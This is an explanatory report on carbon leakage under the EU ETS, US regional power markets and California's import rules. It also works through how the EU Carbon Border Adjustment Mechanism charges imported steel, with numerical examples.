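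In the European Central Bank working paper *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023) found that the carbon market had reduced EU emissions by 2–2.5 percentage points a year. They also found that a rise in emissions from the same industries outside the EU had more than offset this fall, which, taken literally, means a leakage rate above 100%.

They used a triple-difference method, which compares emissions before and after 2005, in regulated and unregulated industries, and inside and outside the EU. Emissions in regulated EU industries fell by 6 percentage points relative to the same industries elsewhere. The researchers counted it as leakage when these industries' emissions fell in the EU and rose abroad at the same time.

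The study examines the EU carbon market, but this definition leaves out cause. Steel and cement output in Asia would have grown after 2005 whatever Europe did. The method also assumes that European policy did not affect the foreign industries it uses as a comparison group. If production did move abroad, that assumption is wrong, and part of the 6-point gap is a rise in foreign emissions rather than a cut in European ones. The divergence between Europe and the rest of the world is real, but the study can't show how much of it the carbon market caused.

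The paper also finds that, in regulated industries, EU companies that bought more of their high-emission inputs from outside the EU tended to produce more, while those that bought them inside the EU tended to produce less. Among foreign-owned companies, this association grew stronger as allowances became more expensive. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers warn that rising prices will strengthen the incentive to switch suppliers. Wang (2025), in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, uses a different method and reports a compatible result. After unexpected changes in European carbon policy, carbon-intensive imports from large emerging economies grew faster, but only temporarily. Both results are about purchases rather than tonnes of emissions, so neither is enough to calculate a leakage rate.

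Kuusi and Wang found a 4% rise in the carbon intensity of imports. This is better evidence about the carbon market because their comparison group was outside it. Chen and colleagues describe the leakage in the published version as small.

*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) calculates leakage rates for manufacturing sectors in many countries. The median was about 3%, but the average was 14% because some country-sector combinations had much higher rates, especially in basic metals and small open economies. These rates cover a range of climate policies, not the EU carbon market alone.

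#### African subsidiaries and national carbon taxes

In *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024) looked for leakage to Africa, which earlier studies had largely missed. They located African subsidiaries of multinationals with operations in Europe, mostly by hand, and had usable data on 4,519 subsidiaries of 776 companies from 2010 to 2019. Almost none of these subsidiaries publish their emissions, so they used estimates for the surrounding area, a square about 11 km across.

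The researchers first compared France, which introduced a carbon tax in 2014, with Germany, which did not. After the tax, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries in Africa rose about 2.5% more than emissions around German-owned ones. Both countries were in the EU carbon market throughout, so this comparison tests the effect of the French tax. The result is also fragile, because the effect fell to about half when the researchers compared subsidiaries in the same African country and year, and disappeared when they looked at all French and German multinationals, including those with less of their business at home.

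Their main analysis uses an effective carbon price for each European country:

effective price = (EU ETS price × share of emissions it covers) + (carbon tax × share of emissions it covers)

In 2019 this price was about €11 per tonne in Germany, all of it from the carbon market, and about €55 in Sweden, of which €45 came from a national tax. The researchers measured each multinational's exposure by averaging these prices according to where it held its European assets in 2007–2009. When a company's exposure rose by one standard deviation, emissions around its African subsidiaries rose by 2–3%. The effect was under 1% in comparisons within the same African country and year, but still statistically significant.

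The appendix estimates the effects of the two policies separately. The effect was 2.6% with carbon taxes alone and −0.3% (standard error 1%) with EU ETS prices alone. The leakage in this study therefore comes from national carbon taxes, which mostly apply to sectors and smaller plants outside the carbon market. But the study could have missed leakage from the carbon market. Its method relies on differences in companies' exposure to carbon prices, and these are much smaller in the carbon market than with taxes because every country in the market has the same allowance price.

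The emissions data are another reason for caution. The database estimates each country's total and spreads it over a map according to population, roads and the location of firms, so an increase in one square could come from a neighbouring business or from the mapping method. In the financial data, more exposed companies reduced their physical assets in Europe by about 3%, while their worldwide assets fell by an estimated 2%, which was not statistically significant. This is somewhat suggestive of a shift abroad, but the worldwide estimate has a wide margin of error and is statistically hard to tell apart from the European one.

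Even if the African effect is real, it may be small in tonnes. In London Business School's *Plugging carbon leakage*, Olbert points out that a 2% cut in Germany's emissions matters a great deal, while a 10% increase in Kenya's is not that serious in absolute terms. The study does not estimate a leakage rate.

### Why measured leakage stayed small

Economists have offered several reasons why the carbon market caused so little measurable leakage. Some come from the nature of the industries, but others depend on rules and prices that are already changing, so leakage may not stay as small in the future.

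The most obvious possible explanation for the low leakage is that companies got most of their allowances for free. Governments gave away all allowances in the first phase and about 90% in the second, mostly in line with past emissions. According to Cameron and Garrone, most industrial sectors received more than they needed, and the surplus had reached about 2 billion allowances by 2013. A company that is given more allowances than it uses has no carbon bill to escape by moving abroad, and it may lose the allowances if it closes its plant.

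There is little direct evidence, however, that free allocation prevented leakage. Ulmer found that it made little difference to trade in sectors that only just qualified for it, and Galeotti and D'Arcangelo concluded that the investment at risk did not by itself justify such generous compensation. In the model forecasts that Chen and colleagues reviewed, subsidies tied to output, which work much like free allocation, lowered the leakage rate by about 6.5 percentage points, but the estimate was not statistically significant. Free allocation may have mattered little for most industries, but nobody has observed what happens to cement or steel without it, and full auctioning would remove it entirely.

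Low prices are a second possible reason. During the years that Koch and Basse Mama studied, an allowance cost between €5 and €32. The price has mostly been between €60 and €100 in recent years, and Koch warned in 2019 that the findings might not hold at higher prices. But a low price doesn't guarantee low leakage. China's pilot markets averaged about $5 per tonne, and studies there found companies moving both investment and emissions within a few years. Among model forecasts, higher carbon prices went with very slightly lower leakage rates. One explanation is that a higher price also increases the cut at home, and the leakage rate is the rise abroad divided by that cut. If a price increase doubles both, the rate stays the same while twice as many tonnes leak.

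Companies may also have passed the cost on to their customers. A producer that can raise its price without losing sales has no reason to leave. If it also received its allowances free, charging customers for them brings a windfall profit. Cameron and Garrone cite research finding that industrial firms did this, and two literature reviews that use it to explain why the market did so little harm. Chen and colleagues add that cement and chemicals have few producers and high profit margins. But companies can pass costs on only if foreign competitors can't undercut them. Customers may not bother to find a new supplier when the carbon price is €20, but at €80 they would save four times as much by switching. This protection would weaken under a stricter policy, unless importers had to pay for carbon too.

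The cost of abandoning expensive plants probably explains much of the German result. Only companies with relatively little fixed capital clearly increased their investment abroad, and MCC attributes the negligible effect in energy-intensive sectors to the high cost of moving. Full auctioning wouldn't lower that cost, but it matters only for plants that still have years of use left. Cameron and Garrone point out that heavy industry needs large investments in entirely new production processes to eliminate most of its emissions. A strict climate policy would therefore force companies to replace their plants sooner, and a company that has to build a new plant anyway can build it elsewhere. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti find that energy-intensive firms are more likely to invest outside the market, which suggests that some would do so.

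Transport costs protect producers of heavy, cheap goods, especially cement, from foreign competition. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as the small share of the world's cement that crosses a border. Chen and colleagues note that most models leave transport costs out, and none of the European studies isolates their effect. Unlike free allocation, freight costs don't disappear when the rules change, but they protect a producer only up to a certain carbon price. Under full auctioning, a carbon price of €35 would add €23 to the cost of a tonne of cement, and a price of €80 would add about €52. If imported cement costs €40 a tonne more than local cement made without a carbon price, the local plant can undercut imports when carbon is at €35 but not at €80. Plants near ports would lose their protection first.

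The last reason is that energy is a small part of most manufacturers' costs. Chen and colleagues cite a review that gives this as one reason for the weak effects in Europe. They add that many of Europe's chemical exports are products such as pharmaceuticals, which use little energy and compete on innovation more than price. Even a much higher carbon price would have little effect on what such products cost. If carbon makes up 0.1% of a product's price, quadrupling the carbon cost raises the price by only 0.3%. But such products also cause few emissions, so even if all their producers stayed in Europe, leakage from cement, steel and basic chemicals could be severe.

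### Extrapolating to a much stricter policy

Under moderate carbon prices and free allocation of allowances, heavy industry did not leave the EU quickly, and investment abroad probably had little effect on emissions. However, the studies are weakest for the largest plants and the longest time spans.

We can't use that record to predict the effect of a policy several times stricter, because relocation may have a threshold. Suppose a plant emits 1 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and producing abroad and shipping the goods back would cost €30 million a year more, not counting carbon. If the carbon price is €20 per tonne and the plant gets 90% of its allowances free, but would lose them by leaving, it pays €2 million a year for carbon and stays. If the price is €80, with full auctioning and no border charge, it pays €80 million and would save €50 million a year by leaving. A researcher who had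 observed this plant only when its carbon bill was below €30 million would have found no leakage, and a straight line fitted to those observations would have predicted none at €80 million. Real industries contain many plants with different thresholds, so relocation would be more gradual, but it could still speed up sharply as the price rose.

The example also leaves out cleaner technology. If the plant could eliminate most of its emissions for €25 million a year, it would do that instead of leaving. Leakage under a strict policy therefore depends on whether cleaning up at home becomes cheaper than moving. We can learn little about that from years of low carbon prices.

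A ban differs even more from anything in the European data, because a company can't pay to keep operating. Free allowances, a low carbon price, the ability to pass on costs and a small energy bill all help a company stay where it is, so none of them limits leakage once the activity is illegal. Only the obstacles to supplying customers from elsewhere still limit it. These include the time and money needed to build new plants and the cost of transport, all of which are large for cement.

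## Electricity imports under carbon markets in California and the US Northeast

Almost none of these obstacles apply to electricity. It crosses state lines instantly and cheaply, customers can't tell which plant produced it, and the plants that could replace a regulated one are often already running on the same grid. Two US carbon markets treat imported power differently. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) in the Northeast puts a price on emissions from its members' power stations but not on imported power, whereas California also makes importers pay.

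### Power plants just outside RGGI

RGGI began in 2009 with ten states, from Maine to Maryland. It caps CO2 emissions from fossil-fuelled power stations larger than 25 megawatts. A utility in New Jersey that buys power from a plant in an uncapped state needs no allowances for that power.

Before the market opened, RGGI (2007) reported particular concern about PJM, a grid that connects New Jersey, Maryland and Delaware to Pennsylvania, West Virginia and other states that had many coal plants and no cap. New York and New England were less exposed because the cap covered their grids completely.

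Grid operators generally run the cheapest available plants first, so a small extra cost can change which plant runs. If a coal plant in Maryland can produce a megawatt-hour (MWh) for $30 and a gas plant in Pennsylvania can produce one for $33, the coal plant runs. But if the coal plant emits 1 tonne of CO2 per MWh and has to buy allowances at $5 per tonne, its cost rises to $35, and the operator runs the gas plant instead, which emits 0.4 tonnes. The leakage rate is 40%, and total emissions fall by 0.6 tonnes.

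The opposite can also happen. If the plant inside RGGI burns gas at a cost of $30 and the one outside burns coal at $31, allowances add $2 to the gas plant's running cost, and the coal plant runs instead. Emissions fall by 0.4 tonnes inside RGGI and rise by 1 tonne outside, so the leakage rate is 250%.

Most measurements resemble the first case. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that RGGI reduced coal-fired generation in its member states and increased gas-fired generation nearby, even though allowances were cheap. An earlier version, *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), estimated that coal plants in the RGGI states cut their output by 10% of capacity, while efficient gas plants raised theirs by 12% of capacity in Pennsylvania and 6% in Ohio.

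Gas was also getting cheaper in those years, which would have favoured gas plants even without a carbon market. Maniloff and Fell controlled for fuel prices and checked power flows between regions. Pennsylvania and Ohio had sent more power to the RGGI states relative to other uncapped regions, which is what leakage would produce.

The size of the leakage is less certain than its direction. In 2015, Maniloff and Fell calculated that a quarter to a third of the apparent cut had leaked. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) reports that the published version of their study implies about 50%, and cites a study by Zhou and Huang that puts the rate between 43% and 85%. All these rates are below 100%, so total emissions still fell.

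Other studies found less leakage. New York's grid operator examined less than two years of the market, up to September 2010, and found no significant effect of RGGI costs on emissions or on power transfers from Pennsylvania. According to Power Magazine, the operator thought allowance prices had been too low to have an effect. Munasib compared the RGGI states with a weighted combination of other states, used to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Relative to that estimate, emissions from coal fell and there was some leakage to neighbouring states, but the power sector's total emissions did not fall.

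Two forecasts are more pessimistic. Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy (CELP 2021) expected increases elsewhere to offset 86% of the CO2 cut if Pennsylvania joined RGGI. A modelling study by the consultancy TCR, cited in testimony to Maryland's legislature in 2026, estimated that RGGI raises emissions across the system by 2.9 million short tons a year, mainly because coal plants in western PJM displace efficient gas plants in New Jersey, as in the second example above. With New Jersey outside RGGI, the increase shrinks to 0.2 million tons. This is only a model result, but it shows why evidence from RGGI's early years may not hold later. Once a region has closed most of its coal plants, a carbon price falls mainly on gas plants, and the plants that replace them may emit more.

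#### The pooled estimates

Chen and colleagues combined 60 estimates from four studies of the US electricity markets and found an average effect of 0.22 on generation outside the regulated area, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.46. The average was 0.05 (0.00 to 0.09) for coal-fired generation and 0.39 (−0.05 to 0.83) for other generation. Only the coal result is statistically significant, and it is close to the threshold.

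Like the pooled results for trade and investment, these figures are not leakage rates. If they are proportions, coal generation outside the regulated area rose by about 5% and other generation by 39%, but the rise in coal could still add more CO2. For example, in a neighbouring region that produces 100 million MWh from coal and 20 million from gas, a 5% rise in coal generation would add 5 million tonnes of CO2, and a 39% rise in gas generation only about 3 million.

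Chen and colleagues find that forecasts and measurements agree better for electricity than for other forms of leakage. That is plausible, because modellers know what each power plant costs to run and which lines connect it to its customers, but know much less about what would make a cement company build its next plant abroad.

### California's charge on imported power

California's carbon market opened in 2013. It covers about 85% of the state's emissions, according to *California's Cap-and-Trade Explained* (Donnison and Aines, 2025), and not just electricity, as Chen and colleagues write. Imports were an obvious weak point because in 2008 they supplied about a third of the state's electricity and caused half of the sector's emissions.

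In *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives*, Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015) used a model of the whole economy to forecast that, if California's carbon market did not cover imported electricity, emissions elsewhere would rise by 45% of the cut in California. This figure describes a market without the import rule that California adopted, although Chen and colleagues quote it as the leakage rate of the state's market.

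California has no authority over power stations in Utah or Arizona. It therefore regulates the "first deliverer", the company that first puts the power on the California grid. For power generated in the state, this is the plant's operator, and for imports it is the importer. Both have to surrender allowances, which makes the rule an early working border adjustment:

allowances due = MWh imported × emission rate

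The difficulty is assigning an emission rate to imported power. According to *Downstream regulation of CO2 emissions in California's electricity sector* (Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2013), an importer that wants to use a particular plant's rate has to prove that the plant was running in the hour in question, that the importer had a right to its power, and that it scheduled the same amount of power into California from the plant's part of the grid. Power without this proof is "unspecified" and gets a default rate of 0.428 tonnes per MWh. The regulator based the default on plants in the West that ran at 60% of capacity or less, most of which burn gas, because these are the most likely to produce more when demand rises.

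A coal plant emits at least 1 tonne per MWh, so an importer of coal power pays less than half as much if it offers no proof of origin. Bushnell and colleagues call this "laundering". An importer with a contract for coal power could also sell the power to a trader and buy back the same amount, so that no documents would link its purchase to the plant. In 2009 California imported more than 20 million MWh of power that importers had identified as coal. If importers had reported all of it as unspecified, about 10 million tonnes of emissions would have disappeared from the state's accounts without any change at a power station.

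If the default rate were raised to 1 tonne per MWh, importers of coal power would gain little by laundering it to hide its origin. But they would also have a stronger reason to look for clean power that someone else was already buying.

### Resource shuffling

Resource shuffling means sending existing clean output to the regulated market and dirty output elsewhere, so that total emissions don't change. Suppose a coal plant in Utah and a hydroelectric dam in Idaho each generate 1 million MWh a year. The coal plant emits 1 tonne of CO2 per MWh and the dam emits none. At first, a California importer buys the coal power and an Idaho utility buys the hydropower. At a carbon price of $17 per tonne, the importer has three options:

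| What the importer does | Emissions it reports | Cost of allowances | Actual emissions of both plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys coal power and reports it as coal | 1,000,000 tonnes | $17 million | 1,000,000 tonnes |
| Buys coal power and reports it as unspecified | 428,000 tonnes | $7.3 million | 1,000,000 tonnes |
| Swaps contracts with the Idaho utility and reports hydropower | 0 tonnes | $0 | 1,000,000 tonnes |

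The swap cuts the importer's reported emissions from 1 million tonnes to zero, although both plants produce the same amount as before. The importer could pay the Idaho utility up to $17 million a year to agree to the swap and still save money. No one has to lie, because the importer does have a contract with the dam and the dam is running.

Bushnell and colleagues compare this to a consumer boycott that fails because other customers buy the boycotted product. A boycott works better when most buyers join it. California is a large buyer, but the West also has a lot of clean power. In the study's 2007 data, sources other than large fossil-fuelled plants, mainly hydroelectric, nuclear and renewable, generated about 178 million MWh outside California, roughly twice the state's total electricity imports.

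The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, at first prohibited shuffling outright. Each company's reporting officer had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that the company had not used any scheme to claim emissions reductions that weren't real. But the rule didn't define shuffling. A federal energy commissioner, Phillip Moeller, complained that this was unsettling companies that sold power to California, and the board suspended enforcement for at least 18 months. It then listed 13 business practices that would not count as laundering or shuffling.

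A precise definition is hard to write because electricity contracts change for many ordinary reasons. In 2007, California utilities took almost half the output of two coal units at the Four Corners plant in NewMexico, and they later gave up their share. If another buyer takes the power, leaving a coal plant has the same effect on emissions as a swap, even though it looks like climate policy.

The ban greatly changes the forecasts. Caron and colleagues estimated that leakage would be only 9% if California charged for imports and prevented shuffling. Coal-heavy states would then sell less power to California and burn less coal, which would partly offset increases elsewhere. An earlier version, *Carbon Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives* (2012), estimated that allowances would cost $65 with the ban and $12 if the market ignored imports. The difference indicates how much importers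 could save by getting around the ban, and so how hard they might try to do it.

### How much shuffling researchers predicted

Bushnell and colleagues simulated the western electricity market with data from 2007. They first capped emissions only from plants in California. To meet a 15% target, these plants cut their emissions by about 6 million tonnes, but emissions across the western grid fell by less than 1 million, which implies a leakage rate of about 86%.

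They then extended the cap to imports and required a 15% cut in the emissions associated with California's electricity use, from 108 to 92 million tonnes. The allowance price was zero because importers could meet the whole target by relabelling coal power as unspecified, without any plant changing its output. Relabelling was not enough to meet a 25% target, but that target's nominal cut of 27 million tonnes reduced emissions across the West by only 2 to 3 million.

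Those results assume fairly strict limits on shuffling. When the researchers let importers abandon their coal contracts and buy up to 10% more of the Northwest's hydropower than before, the allowance price returned to zero, even with the 25% target and a default rate of 1 tonne per MWh. A cap on the entire western grid would have delivered the full 27 million tonnes at a price of about $41.

The simulation covers only the short run and assumes that hydroelectric, nuclear and renewable plants produce the same amount with or without the policy, so cuts can come only from using less power, switching between fossil-fuelled plants, or leakage and shuffling. *UC Berkeley report demonstrates need for strict resource shuffling rules in cap-and-trade* (2013), a critique of the model on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, accepts this assumption for the paper's purpose but not for predicting how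 the whole carbon market would perform. Over several years, a carbon price could also lead companies to build new clean plants, which would actually reduce emissions.

*Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers* (Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant, 2021) repeated the exercise for 2019 with a carbon price of $17 per ton. With the price applied to every plant in the western US, modelled emissions were 19,460 tons an hour. With the price applied only in California and no charge on imports, they were 27,890 tons. California's rule, as modelled, also produced 27,890 tons, whatever the default rate, because clean plants outside the state sold to California and other plants served everyone else.

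The researchers also modelled a charge that didn't let importers prove a lower emissions rate. When all imports were charged at 0.428 tonnes per MWh, emissions fell to 27,210 tons, but this was only 8% of the reduction achieved by pricing every plant's emissions. A much higher uniform rate would have reduced emissions more, but out-of-state wind and solar farms would then have paid for emissions they didn't cause, while identical farms in California paid nothing. Other states could have challenged that as discrimination.

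### What happened in practice

Actual emissions across the West in 2019 were 25,520 tons an hour, about 8% lower than in Fowlie and colleagues' simulation of California's rule. The emissions that importers reported differed from the simulation far more. In the simulation, imports accounted for 5% of the 2,810 tons an hour that California counted as its own, or about 140 tons. In reality, they accounted for 34% of 4,560 tons, or about 1,550. Importers therefore reported about eleven times as many emissions as they would have if they had shuffled as freely as the model allowed.

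Fowlie and colleagues suggest that detailed rules and operating constraints, which are hard to model, limited the shuffling. Long contracts and the cost of negotiating new ones could have had the same effect. But part of the 8% gap in total emissions may come from error in the model, which leaves out the cost of starting and stopping plants and includes only some of the limits on transmission. The model's electricity prices were also lower than actual prices.

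There is some evidence that shuffling occurred. *Leakage in California's Carbon Market* (Cullenward 2014) found that early trading was consistent with the leakage expected after the regulator relaxed its rules. Fowlie and colleagues report that more than half of the reduction in California's official emissions since 2006 came from electricity imports. Some of that reduction is probably real, since new wind and solar farms were replacing fossil fuels across the West, but the official accounts can't separate it from changes in contracts.

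Lo Prete and colleagues tried to measure the leakage directly. They compared western power plants with similar plants on the separate eastern and Texas grids, before and after the market opened. Because California also counts emissions from imports, they used a different leakage rate from the standard one:

leakage rate = 1 − (fall in emissions across the western grid ÷ fall in emissions that California counts)

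In the example with the dam, California's counted emissions fall by 1 million tonnes but the grid's emissions don't fall, so the leakage rate is 100%. For the real market, Lo Prete and colleagues estimated a leakage rate between 41% and 218% in 2013 and between 17% and 177% in 2016. Their simulation of the same plants gave 96% for 2013 and 83% for 2016.

The measured ranges are too wide to establish whether the market raised or lowered total emissions. Leakage may even have been below the ranges, because Lo Prete and colleagues counted only the seasons and times of day in which plants inside and outside California had changed in the directions that leakage would produce, which excluded evidence against leakage. They also had no direct measure of how much the policy had reduced emissions from imports, which their formula required, so they estimated it from their simulation.

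Changes in generation suggest, but do not prove, that importers passed off coal power as unspecified. After 2013, gas plants in California ran less and coal plants in other western states ran more. But California's gas plants cut back mainly during the day, when solar power was growing rapidly, while coal generation increased most in the evening. Lo Prete and colleagues acknowledge that other policies and market changes probably explain part of this pattern.

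### Proving the origin of a network service

Like electricity, AI services travel over a network at very little cost, so even a small price difference could move business across a border, as it did under RGGI. The main limits are the capacity of the connection and the spare capacity of suppliers on the other side.

A charge based on origin depends on proof of origin. Power from all plants mixes on the grid, so California has to rely on contracts and schedules to establish where its imports came from. An online service that forwards requests to AI models in several countries would create a similar problem, because customers see the answer but not the computer that produced it. If the charge for an unknown origin is lower than the charge for the worst known one, suppliers with the worst origins won't disclose them, but if it is higher, suppliers who can't afford the paperwork will pay too much.

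Mehling and Ritz (2023) favour charging producers for their actual emissions, although they accept that this makes a border charge harder to administer. But even perfect proof of those emissions would not prevent shuffling, because the importer with the hydropower contract really is buying hydropower. A charge on imports reduces total emissions only if buyers run short of existing clean power to switch to, so that someone has to build more or the coal plant has to run less.

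## How the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism works

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a charge on imports of steel, cement and other heavy goods, on the same principle as California's charge on imported power. *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) sets out its rules, and *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) simplified them shortly before the charge took effect. From October 2023 to December 2025, importers only had to report the emissions embedded in their goods. They have owed money on their imports since 1 January 2026, but they cannot pay until February 2027.

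To see how the charge works, suppose a Dutch company buys 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled steel coil from a mill in India, and the steel arrives in Rotterdam in February 2026.

### Covered goods and authorised importers

CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Customs officers identify these goods by the product codes that importers already enter on customs declarations. Goods from countries that belong to the EU carbon market, or have fully linked their own market to it, are exempt as long as producers there get no rebates beyond those the EU allows. India has no such link, so the charge applies to the Dutch company's steel.

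The shipment is also well above the yearly threshold. Under the 2025 amendment, a company owes nothing if it imports no more than 50 tonnes of steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser combined in a calendar year. The original law exempted only consignments worth up to €150. The European Union expects the new threshold to exempt the vast majority of importers while still covering at least 99% of embedded emissions, because a small share of importers accounts for most of them. The Commission checks this coverage every year and can change the threshold. The exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen.

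A company that imports 51 tonnes owes the charge on all 51, not just on the tonne above the 50-tonne threshold, so companies have a reason to split their imports. An importer could divide 1,000 tonnes among 21 shell companies, with just under 48 tonnes each. National authorities must disregard such an arrangement if it has no valid commercial purpose, and the Commission sends them a list of importers that have passed 90% of the threshold.

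Above 50 tonnes, only an "authorised CBAM declarant" may import covered goods, and customs officers must refuse anyone else's. The Dutch company applies for this status through an online registry. It must show that it has no outstanding tax debts and can afford the charge, and declare that it has committed no serious customs or tax offences in the past five years. A recently founded company must also provide a bank guarantee for the amount it expects to owe. An importer based outside the EU needs a customs representative, who takes on the liability. To avoid delays at ports in early 2026, the EU let companies that had applied by 31 March keep importing while they waited for a decision.

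### Emissions at the foreign mill

A customs officer can weigh a coil, but nothing in the steel shows how much CO2 its production released. That number has to come from the mill. If the mill uses inputs that are themselves covered goods, the calculation includes their emissions too:

embedded emissions per tonne = (mill's own emissions + emissions embedded in its inputs) ÷ tonnes produced

Suppose the Indian mill buys 105,000 tonnes of steel slab, whose production emitted 1.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, and rolls it into 100,000 tonnes of coil. The slab accounts for 189,000 tonnes of CO2. If rolling releases another 11,000 tonnes, the total is 200,000 tonnes, or 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coil. Without the rule on inputs, the mill would appear to emit only 0.11 tonnes per tonne. Inputs produced under the EU carbon market or a fully linked one don't count, because their makers have faced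 the carbon price. The 2025 amendment also excludes some steel and aluminium finishing steps that the EU carbon market doesn't cover.

For steel and aluminium, importers count only direct emissions, such as those from furnaces. For cement and fertilisers, they also count emissions from generating the electricity the plant used. The rules differ partly because European governments may compensate some industries for the carbon cost in their power bills. *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* (Silva, 2026) reports that 15 member states paid €6.9 billion in such compensation in 2025. If steel importers had to pay for electricity emissions in full, they could face a cost that their European competitors partly get back.

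The Dutch company can use the mill's own emissions figure only if an accredited verifier has checked it, normally after visiting the plant. To make this easier, the mill can register with the Commission and share one verified report with all its European customers. The EU cannot require an Indian mill to do any of this, but the mill has a commercial incentive because its customers will otherwise pay according to a default value.

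The default value is the average emission intensity of the product in the exporting country, plus a mark-up. If there are no reliable data for that country, the Commission uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emission intensities. *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* (Smith, 2026) reports a charge of €254.13 per tonne for Indian hot-rolled coil imported in the first quarter of 2026 at the default value. Nick Ogilvie of CarbonChain, a carbon accounting company, told Smith that using actual emissions could reduce this about five-fold, to roughly €51. A verified report could therefore save the importer some €200,000 on a shipment of 1,000 tonnes.

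California's low default emissions value rewarded importers of coal power for withholding its origin. The EU's higher default removes this advantage for most producers, but not for the dirtiest. If the default for a product is 3.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne and a mill emits 3.5, its customers pay less by using the default. The mark-up makes this true of fewer mills, but it also overcharges cleaner producers that can't afford verification.

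### How the charge rises as free allocation ends

One CBAM certificate covers one tonne of CO2 or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. Its price follows the EU carbon market. For each quarter of 2026, it is the average price at that quarter's EU allowance auctions, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. The first-quarter price was €75.36. *CBAM Certificates*, a page from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, gives €75.28 for the second quarter. *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (Oral, 2026), an article in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya, reports that the third-quarter price, due on 5 October, was higher.

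The Dutch company doesn't have to buy a certificate for every tonne of CO2 embedded in its steel, because European steelmakers still receive some of their allowances free. It pays only for the part that a European producer would also have to pay for:

charge per tonne of product = certificate price × (embedded emissions − benchmark × CBAM factor)

The benchmark stands for the free allowances that a European producer would have received per tonne of product before the phase-out began. The CBAM factor is the share of that free allocation that remains in a given year. In 2026 it is 97.5%, a reduction of 2.5%. With the mill's 2.0 tonnes of embedded emissions and an illustrative benchmark of 1.5, the calculation is:

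€75.36 × (2.0 − 1.5 × 0.975) = €75.36 × 0.5375 = €40.51

The company therefore owes about €40,500 for its 1,000 tonnes. For each tonne of steel, a European mill with the same emissions, benchmark and allowance price would receive 1.4625 free allowances and also pay €40.51 for its remaining emissions.

If importers had to pay for all 2.0 tonnes in 2026, they would pay €150.72 per tonne of steel, nearly four times as much as the European mill, and the charge would work as a protective tariff. If instead free allocation ended but the charge stayed at €40.51, European steelmakers would pay €110.21 more per tonne than importers, and the carbon market would have given imports an advantage. So the charge has to rise at the same rate as free allocation falls.

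EU law reduces the CBAM factor slowly until 2028 and much faster after that. The table uses the yearly factors in *Development of the CBAM factor*, a chart from the German fastener distributor REYHER, and keeps the certificate price constant at €75.36.

| Year | CBAM factor | CO2 charged per tonne of steel | Charge per tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 0.5375 tonnes | €40.51 |
| 2027 | 95% | 0.5750 tonnes | €43.33 |
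| 2028 | 90% | 0.6500 tonnes | €48.98 |
| 2029 | 77.5% | 0.8375 tonnes | €63.11 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 1.2275 tonnes | €92.50 |
| 2031 | 39% | 1.4150 tonnes | €106.63 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 1.6025 tonnes | €120.76 |
| 2033 | 14% | 1.7900 tonnes | €134.89 |
| 2034 | 0% | 2.0000 tonnes | €150.72 |

The charge on this steel rises most in 2030, by more than €29. Between 2026 and 2028 it rises by less than €9, so trade data from those years will be of little use for estimating the effect of the full charge.

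The phase-out of free allocation raises the charge most, in percentage terms, for goods with emissions close to the benchmark. WTO Center's *How will free allocation be accounted for*, a guide from a Vietnamese trade information centre, gives the example of a product with 1.2 tonnes of embedded emissions and a benchmark of 1. Its importer pays for about 19% of the emissions in 2026 and all of them in 2034, a more than fivefold increase. REYHER's example is an alloy steel product with 6.732 tonnes of embedded emissions and a benchmark of 1.613. At €80 per certificate, 1,000 tonnes of it would cost the importer about €413,000 in 2026 and €539,000 in 2034. The increase is only 30% because free allocation covered less than a quarter of the product's emissions in 2026.

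In every year, though, an extra tonne of CO2 costs the full certificate price. If the Indian mill emitted 3.0 tonnes per tonne of coil instead of 2.0, the charge in 2026 would rise by €75.36 to €115.87. A mill with a verified report and emissions above its free-allocation adjustment can therefore save its customers the full certificate price for each tonne of CO2 it cuts, even while most of the benchmark is still free.

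The benchmarks and the carbon price in the formula can also change. According to Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme*, a Norwegian summary of the rules, the benchmarks for 2026 are estimates, and updated ones apply from 2027. In its December 2025 proposal to extend CBAM, the European Commission expected the end of free allocation to raise the carbon price by increasing demand for allowances at auction. The effect may be modest, since ending free allocation doesn't by itself lower the cap on emissions.

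### Carbon prices paid abroad

If the Indian mill has already paid for its emissions at home, charging the full amount at the border would make it pay twice. The importer can therefore deduct a carbon price paid in another country, either through a tax or by buying allowances. The Commission set the detailed rules in November 2026 in Implementing Regulation 2026/2498 (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The recognised schemes include those of China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the UK. A scheme must bind producers and cover exports as well as goods sold at home. Otherwise a government could refund the carbon price on exports and still let its exporters claim the deduction.

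The deduction covers only the carbon price actually paid, after free allowances, refunds and other compensation. Suppose India charges €20 per tonne of CO2, and the mill emits 2 tonnes per tonne of coil but gets allowances for half of its emissions free. It pays €20 per tonne of coil, so the charge at the EU border falls from €40.51 to €20.51. Deducting €40 for both tonnes would have reduced the charge to €0.51, even though the mill had paid only €20.

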